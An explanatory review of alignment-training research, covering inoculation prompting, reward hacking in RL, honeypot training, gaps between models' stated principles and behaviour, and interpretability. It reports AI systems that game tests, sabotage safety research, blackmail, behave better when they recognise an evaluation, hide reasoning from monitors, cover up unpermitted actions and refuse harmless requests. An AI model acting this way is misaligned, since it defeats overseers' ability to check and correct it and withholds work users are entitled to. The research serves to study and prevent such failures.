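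Another explanation, from Riché and Warncke's *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026), is that a model can learn to show a trait only when a particular text is in its prompt. It may learn this link early in training, which leaves little pressure to change its behaviour on other prompts. Any fixed text could have this effect, and in some of the paper's experiments irrelevant sentences also suppressed traits, including ones the researchers wanted to keep. Using thousands of rewordings of the instruction usually restored the wanted trait, but in most cases the unwanted one came back as well. Part of the benefit in some experiments therefore comes from changing the prompt between training and testing. This isn't the whole effect, because the placebos failed elsewhere.

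### Cheating on tests in reinforcement learning

Both October papers studied SFT. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to RL in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Reward hacking means earning a reward without doing the task, for example by making a program exit before any test can fail. Models that learned to do this on programming tasks also sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users. Later safety training on chats eliminated the misconduct in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent.

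Telling the model during RL that hacking was acceptable worked much better. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models still hacked, but their misconduct in other situations fell by 75 to 90%. Anthropic has since started using the method to train Claude. MacDiarmid and colleagues think that pretraining teaches models to associate cheating with bad character, and that the instruction interrupts this association.

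Attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. Golechha, Black and Bloom (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026) trained Olmo-7B with six different instructions and found no clear benefit. However, hacking caused only limited and inconsistent misconduct in their models, so there was less for an instruction to prevent. Jose and Stastny (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026) got a clearer result with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems whose tests were incorrect, so it could pass only by cheating. Models that learned to hack without an inoculating instruction became more misaligned, while inoculated models scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack.

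Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that a general instruction seems to be enough in RL, whereas Wichers and colleagues needed quite specific ones for SFT. One likely reason is that in RL the model writes its responses with the instruction in context, so they already follow from it, while in SFT the instruction has to account for text that somebody else wrote. This fits MacDiarmid and colleagues' finding that adding the instruction to finished transcripts and then training on them with SFT didn't prevent the wider misconduct.

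### A ruthless instruction before good conduct

If an instruction to misbehave weakens the effect of bad examples, it should strengthen the effect of good ones. In the formula, $T^*$ is then close to zero and $T_0(s)$ is high, so training should greatly reduce the trait.

Kutasov and colleagues tried this with the honeypot data, using a "ruthless" instruction that told the model to "stop at nothing to achieve your goals". Training on very well-behaved responses reduced misconduct more when this instruction came before them, although they give no separate figure for the effect.

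Good conduct is unlikely after such an instruction, so training on it changes the model more. It also trains the model to ignore pressure to misbehave, which may help in honeypots that exert similar pressure. A related method, recontextualization, generates responses under an instruction not to misbehave, then trains the model on them under an instruction that permits misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues describe it as teaching models to resist misbehaviour even when their instructions allow it.

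### Prompts that bring the trait back

An inoculated model can still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those 90 examples. After training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most copies gave that name in no more than 1% of responses. Putting the instruction back in the prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%.

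The prompts "When roleplaying, be funny!" and "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the persona back in some copies. The opposite instruction had never appeared in training, so the model could ignore the word "never" without raising its loss, much as the Sokoban models ignored instructions that had never varied. But when training used a different instruction, only prompts very similar to it brought the persona back.

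*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that the model's internal activity is a better predictor of which prompts will bring a trait back than the prompts' wording. Prompts that bring the trait back more strongly put the model in a state closer to the one produced by the training prompt. This evidence is correlational and covers two behaviours in Qwen2.5 models.

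Training a model on its own responses reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues taught GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction asking for them. When they later restored the instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own responses, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, adding written reasoning to the same answers lowered the corresponding rate from 6.3% to 3.1%. The reasoning may work as a longer inoculation, since it often includes a statement that the user wants a wrong answer.

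*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes using the instruction only on examples that contain the unwanted trait. Clean examples get neutral, unrelated or negated prompts, so the model has to learn which wording calls for the trait. The developer first has to work out which examples are clean.

### Where the comparison with an actor fails

The actor understands what the director wants, and early explanations of inoculation prompting assumed something similar about models. In an online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a member of Wichers and colleagues' project says the original theory was that the method made the instructions match what training rewarded. The same person now thinks the method works by prompting the model to behave worse than the training data, so that training doesn't strengthen a cheating persona.

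An instruction can also stop a model from learning a trait when it states the opposite of that trait. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy that had been told to love owls. This raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Telling the model during training that it hated owls prevented the increase, as did telling it that it loved them. An instruction to love birds did not prevent it. These results, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that the word "owl" mattered more than the attitude towards owls.

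Jose and Stastny's main experiment separates the effect of an instruction from the effect of believing what it says. They trained a model on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The model then defended this view in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably. After RL taught it to hack, it scored higher on misalignment (0.37 to 0.55 across runs) than hacking models that had not seen the documents (0.25 to 0.36). In this it differed from an actor who sincerely believes that the villainy is only part of the play, and who would therefore have no reason to become villainous.

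Documents could still influence what the model learned from RL. When another set linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, models that learned to hack also became more likely to reason that way. Jose and Stastny conclude that their documents could create a new association, as in the cheese experiment, but couldn't override the existing one between cheating and bad character. They tested only one model and one set of programming problems, and larger or more carefully written sets of documents might work better.

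## Understanding a lesson versus reciting it

A model can understand a lesson in one sense but not in others. Jose and Stastny's model could argue in debates that reward hacking was a helpful way to find flaws, yet learning to hack still made it more misaligned. A milder version happens in schools when a student gets full marks for explaining in an exam why copying is wrong, then copies the next essay.

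### Four abilities that can come apart

Suppose a company trains its help desk model on the principle that nobody gets into an account without the owner's consent.

| What the model does | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Recalls the principle | Ask what the company's policy is, with no policy in the prompt, and check the answer for omissions and inventions |
| Endorses it | Ask what the model itself thinks a help desk should do |
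| Applies it | Send requests unlike those in training, such as one for a colleague's home address |
| Acts because of it | Change only whether the owner has consented, then change only things that shouldn't matter, such as a sign that a supervisor is listening |

A trainee can recite a policy they think is silly. Another may believe in consent but still give in to a charming caller. Native speakers apply grammar rules they couldn't state. A trainee who knows the supervisor is listening may get every case right without thinking about the account's owner.

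Research on language models has mostly measured the gap between endorsing a principle and applying it. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) found that models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic on a questionnaire but scored 65.6% on a behavioural task, and that three-quarters of them overestimated their altruism. Comparing the two percentages assumes that the questionnaire and the task share a scale. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing models with one another, and it found that their self-descriptions were largely unrelated to how people rated their behaviour. It suggests that later training teaches models to describe themselves as helpful assistants without making them behave that way.

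In the same work, models' self-descriptions on a trait close to helpfulness had a correlation of 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A developer who relied on automated judges would have concluded that the models described themselves accurately.

A model's self-descriptions may not be about that model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better than its own answers did (+0.35 against +0.24). Questions about capable AI agents in general worked about as well as questions about the model itself. When a model endorses a principle, its answer may only reflect expectations about AI systems in general.

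### What recall of the constitution predicted

Kutasov and colleagues tested the first three abilities in models trained on documents about Claude's constitution. They used factual questions for recall, open-ended questions about values for endorsement, and the blackmail scenario, which the constitution doesn't mention, for application. They take the correlation between the three scores as a sign that the models had partly internalised the constitution, although the models with the most document training tended to do best on all three. During RL, recall improved but endorsement did not.

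The models also answered differently when asked "what does Claude think" than when asked "what do you think". A model that regarded itself as Claude should answer both the same way, so Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the models had not fully taken on the Claude persona. They found the same difference in Claude Opus 4.5, a released model.

A new employee might likewise describe the company's values accurately but give different views as their own. The comparison is limited because both of the model's answers are self-descriptions, which predict conduct poorly. The gap between the answers may still matter, since Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when a scenario gave the AI system another name. Testing which answer better predicts a model's conduct would show how much the gap matters.

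### Teaching to the test

Drilling pupils on past exam papers raises their marks but makes those marks a worse measure of what the pupils know. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the best-documented case of this in alignment training. Anthropic trained it on synthetic honeypots much like the ones in its evaluation, and its blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. In situations very different from that training, it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models.

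These released models differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that the honeypots were the cause. But in the better-controlled experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, the advice data reduced misconduct on a broader automated audit and the imitation honeypots did not. The programming models that improved only on their training problems after self-distillation had a similar weakness.

Kutasov and colleagues object to training a model on scenarios like those in the test, partly because it makes the test less informative. If a blackmail scenario stands in for a wide range of misconduct, a model trained on blackmail scenarios will pass the test but keep most of the misconduct. They think direct training is reasonable for a narrow fault, such as one particular jailbreak, where the test covers everything the developer wants to fix.

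Sonnet 4.5 may also have learned to recognise tests. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model's rate of misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly dropped to 0%. When researchers subtracted a pattern of internal activity associated with recognising an evaluation, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Subtracting the pattern only partly removes the recognition and may disturb other things, so 8% is not a precise estimate of how the model behaves unobserved. But the result does show that the 0% score depended on the model's internal state as well as on its principles.

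### Making principles and behaviour agree

If a model's stated principles don't match its behaviour, a developer could train for the match itself. Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, asked a model two separate questions. One, $q$, asked how it handles some kind of request, and the model answered with an explanation $e$. The other, $x$, was a request of that kind, and the model responded with $y$. A score $\phi(e,y)$ measured how well the explanation fitted the response, and RL raised the expected score. The gradient of the loss has two parts:

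$$\nabla L=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi(e,y)\big(\underbrace{\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}_{\text{changes the behaviour}}+\underbrace{\nabla\log p_\theta(e\mid q)}_{\text{changes the explanation}}\big)\Big]$$

A developer can use either part or both. Using only the first is like making a student who copies act on what they wrote in the exam, and using only the second is like asking that student to admit to copying.

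Pres and colleagues first tested the method on a task with exact answers. They taught a model to imitate 100 named coins, each with its own probability of heads. For half of the coins, the model also learned to state the probability. For the other half, it learned only to write flips, which it could do accurately without being able to state the probability. They then rewarded the model for stating probabilities that fitted its own flips on 40 of those coins. If it writes 70 heads in 100 flips, a stated probability of 0.7 gives those flips a log-likelihood of −61.1, and 0.5 gives −69.3, so RL favours the accurate report.

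They measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect reports and 0 for reports no better than always giving the average. On ten coins left out of this training, $R^2$ rose from 0.24 to 0.64. A model that had been given the true probabilities of the other 90 coins reached 0.62.

The other task was closer to actual behavior. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct described in two or three sentences how it handles a category of requests, such as those that could elicit hate speech, and separately answered requests from that category. Copies of the model judged whether each response complied with the stated rule. Each judge followed a different ethical theory, so a vague rule would lead to disagreement and receive a lower score.

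The table shows the results of changing the rules, the behaviour or both. The first column measures how much the rules helped another model, Gemini, predict refusals, as the share of its errors that they eliminated. If Gemini was right 70% of the time without the rules and 94% with them, the value would be 0.8. A negative value means Gemini made more errors with the rules than without them. The last column gives the share of cases in which the model refused a request that it should have refused under its own rule.

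| What training changed | Help in predicting refusals | Harmful requests that succeeded | Refused when its rule implied refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.09 | 15% | 36% |
| The rules | 0.81 | Below 15% | 92% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% | 91% |
| The behaviour | −0.29 | 0.5% | 62% |

Changing the behaviour made the model much safer, but it also refused 10% of ordinary harmless chats instead of 1%. Changing the rules made the model much easier to predict, but in some of the examples the new rules no longer covered the harmful behaviour. One user asked which university applicants from minority backgrounds might struggle with the programme's "traditional values". The original model had a rule against promoting discrimination but offered to help anyway. After training, it still offered to help, but its rule now covered only things like instructions for suicide and recipes for explosives. The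 judges gave this a perfect score for consistency. The new rule is more honest than the old one and would be useful to an auditor, but it isn't a moral improvement.

A model's behaviour can also agree with a rule without being caused by it. In another example, a user wanted a policy giving an AI assistant ultimate control over a company's projects. After behaviour training, the model refused because such a policy would concentrate power unfairly. But the rule it had stated for such requests, as Pres and colleagues quote it, was not to claim to be conscious. The judges again found perfect agreement, since a refusal can hardly break a rule about what not to write. In the test behind the table's last column, a comparison model rewarded for good responses, without reference to any stated rule, did slightly better than the one trained to follow its own rules. The link with a principle may therefore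 have contributed little to the improvement in behaviour.

Without safeguards, the models tended to take a shortcut and report that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation. Pres and colleagues had to prescribe the form of the explanations and penalise needless refusals to prevent this. They also warn that training can only teach a model to describe behaviour that comes up during training, so it may not cover rare misconduct.

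### Explanations that keep up with changed behaviour

When a model is trained to describe itself, the descriptions it learns from come from the model as it was before training, so they may become outdated as training changes it. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspective Coupling* that the model can still learn to describe its current behaviour.

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B answered multiple-choice questions that contained a hint such as "Hint: A". The researchers removed the hint and recorded whether the answer changed. They then trained the model to predict this when asked, while holding its answers close to those of the original model:

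$$L=-\log p_\theta(e_0\mid q)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the original model, $e_0$ is the correct explanation of its behaviour, and $q$ is the question about the effect of the hint. The second term limited the change in behaviour but did not prevent it. Suppose the original model chose A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model chooses B both times. The trained model would have learned the explanation "my answer would change to B" from the original model's behaviour, but the correct explanation is now "my answer would not change".

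In such conflicts on new questions, the trained model described its own behaviour 79% of the time. The figure was 82% when the model judged people's conduct in Reddit posts and the cue was whether the story was in the first or third person, and 63% when the question was whether it would refuse a request and the cue was the user's stated role. Without the second term, the model's behaviour drifted further, and it described its old behaviour better than its new behaviour.

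Guo and colleagues also added training that changed the model's behaviour without explaining the change. They taught it arbitrary answers to nonsense questions, and it then correctly explained the effect of hints on 90.5% of those questions and 79.8% of new ones. A copy not trained on these answers predicted this behaviour no better than chance. When they added warm, empathetic dialogues, which make models more likely to agree with users, the model's explanations changed along with its behaviour.

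The conditions for the effect are less clear. It survived deliberate errors in the training data as long as at least 70% of the explanations were right, and disappeared at 60%. But it also survived when all the explanations described Llama-3.1-8B's behaviour, which matched Qwen's only 53% of the time, although accuracy fell from 88% to 69%. Random errors may weaken the effect more than consistent differences between two models.

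This kind of explanation comes closer to the fourth ability than a statement of values does, because we can test whether the hint made a difference by removing it. But the question already names the hint, so the model doesn't have to find the cause itself. A model can also accurately report that it followed a hint and still follow hints afterward.

### How far alignment training reaches

Kutasov and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that alignment training can generalise well if it teaches principles. In December, Lindsey (2026), from another team at Anthropic, was more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey also mentioned incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems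 or tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

The two assessments are compatible, since "often" allows for exceptions. The advice data was the best of many datasets that Kutasov and colleagues tried, and the more obvious choice, the imitation honeypots, failed to generalise. Still, Anthropic had many methods to choose from and a great deal of practice by December, so Lindsey's judgement is a reason to doubt that good results on a few honeypots will extend to everything a model does. But it is a general assessment in a post about research priorities, and it can't show which kinds of teaching fail.

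*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) provides some evidence on the other side. AI agents devised training methods to reduce ten known faults, such as deception and giving in to jailbreaks, and used public benchmarks to measure progress. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in long audit conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This shows generalisation between tests of the same fault, but Lindsey's complaint concerns character, which ought to carry over between faults.

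### Acting for a reason

Behavioural tests can show a good deal about why a model acts as it does. Suppose the help desk model refuses a spouse without the owner's consent, agrees when the only change is a signed consent form, and doesn't react to the caller's tone or to signs of supervision. Its decisions depend on consent, at least in the cases tested. But ten such details, each present or absent, allow 1,024 combinations, and two models that agree on all of them might still differ when an eleventh detail is added.

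The possibility that the model recognises a test is harder to rule out this way, because any scenario a researcher writes may look like one. Researchers also cannot rely on the model's written reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

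Examining a model's internals can distinguish between causes that produce the same behavior. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a small example, which the researchers call preliminary. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions in a set, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when a sentence before each question suggested that the user meant harm. The model might have been confused or withholding the answer. Weakening a single internal feature associated with refusal restored accuracy to 93%, so the model still had the knowledge to answer, and the refusal feature was blocking it. This links the wrong answers to harm, but it doesn't show that the model had any understanding of why harm matters.

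Guo and colleagues used a similar approach to check their models' explanations. They copied internal activity from one question into another, one position at a time, and measured how much this changed the answer and the explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the model trained with the limit on behavioural change, compared with 0.527 in the model trained without it. The model trained with the limit seems to use some of the same internal processing to act and to explain its action. This is good evidence that its explanation is more than a recitation.

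Other tools are designed to detect thoughts that a model doesn't express. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe its internal activity in words and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. A description that leaves out something important makes the reconstruction worse. They used this method to detect Claude Opus 4.6's unspoken awareness that it was being tested. Because the training doesn't directly reward true descriptions, they checked their findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

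A description can also mention a principle that plays no part in the decision. To show that a model acts because of a principle, researchers have to change the internal activity that represents it and see whether the model's conduct changes. None of these studies did this for a principle in a model's constitution. A practical first step would be to compare the two versions of Claude Sonnet 4 that misbehaved about 1% of the time, one trained on imitation honeypots and the other on advice. Researchers could subtract the internal activity that represents recognizing a test from each version. If the misconduct came back only in the version trained on honeypots, the advice would have taught the other version something that doesn't depend on believing it is being watched.
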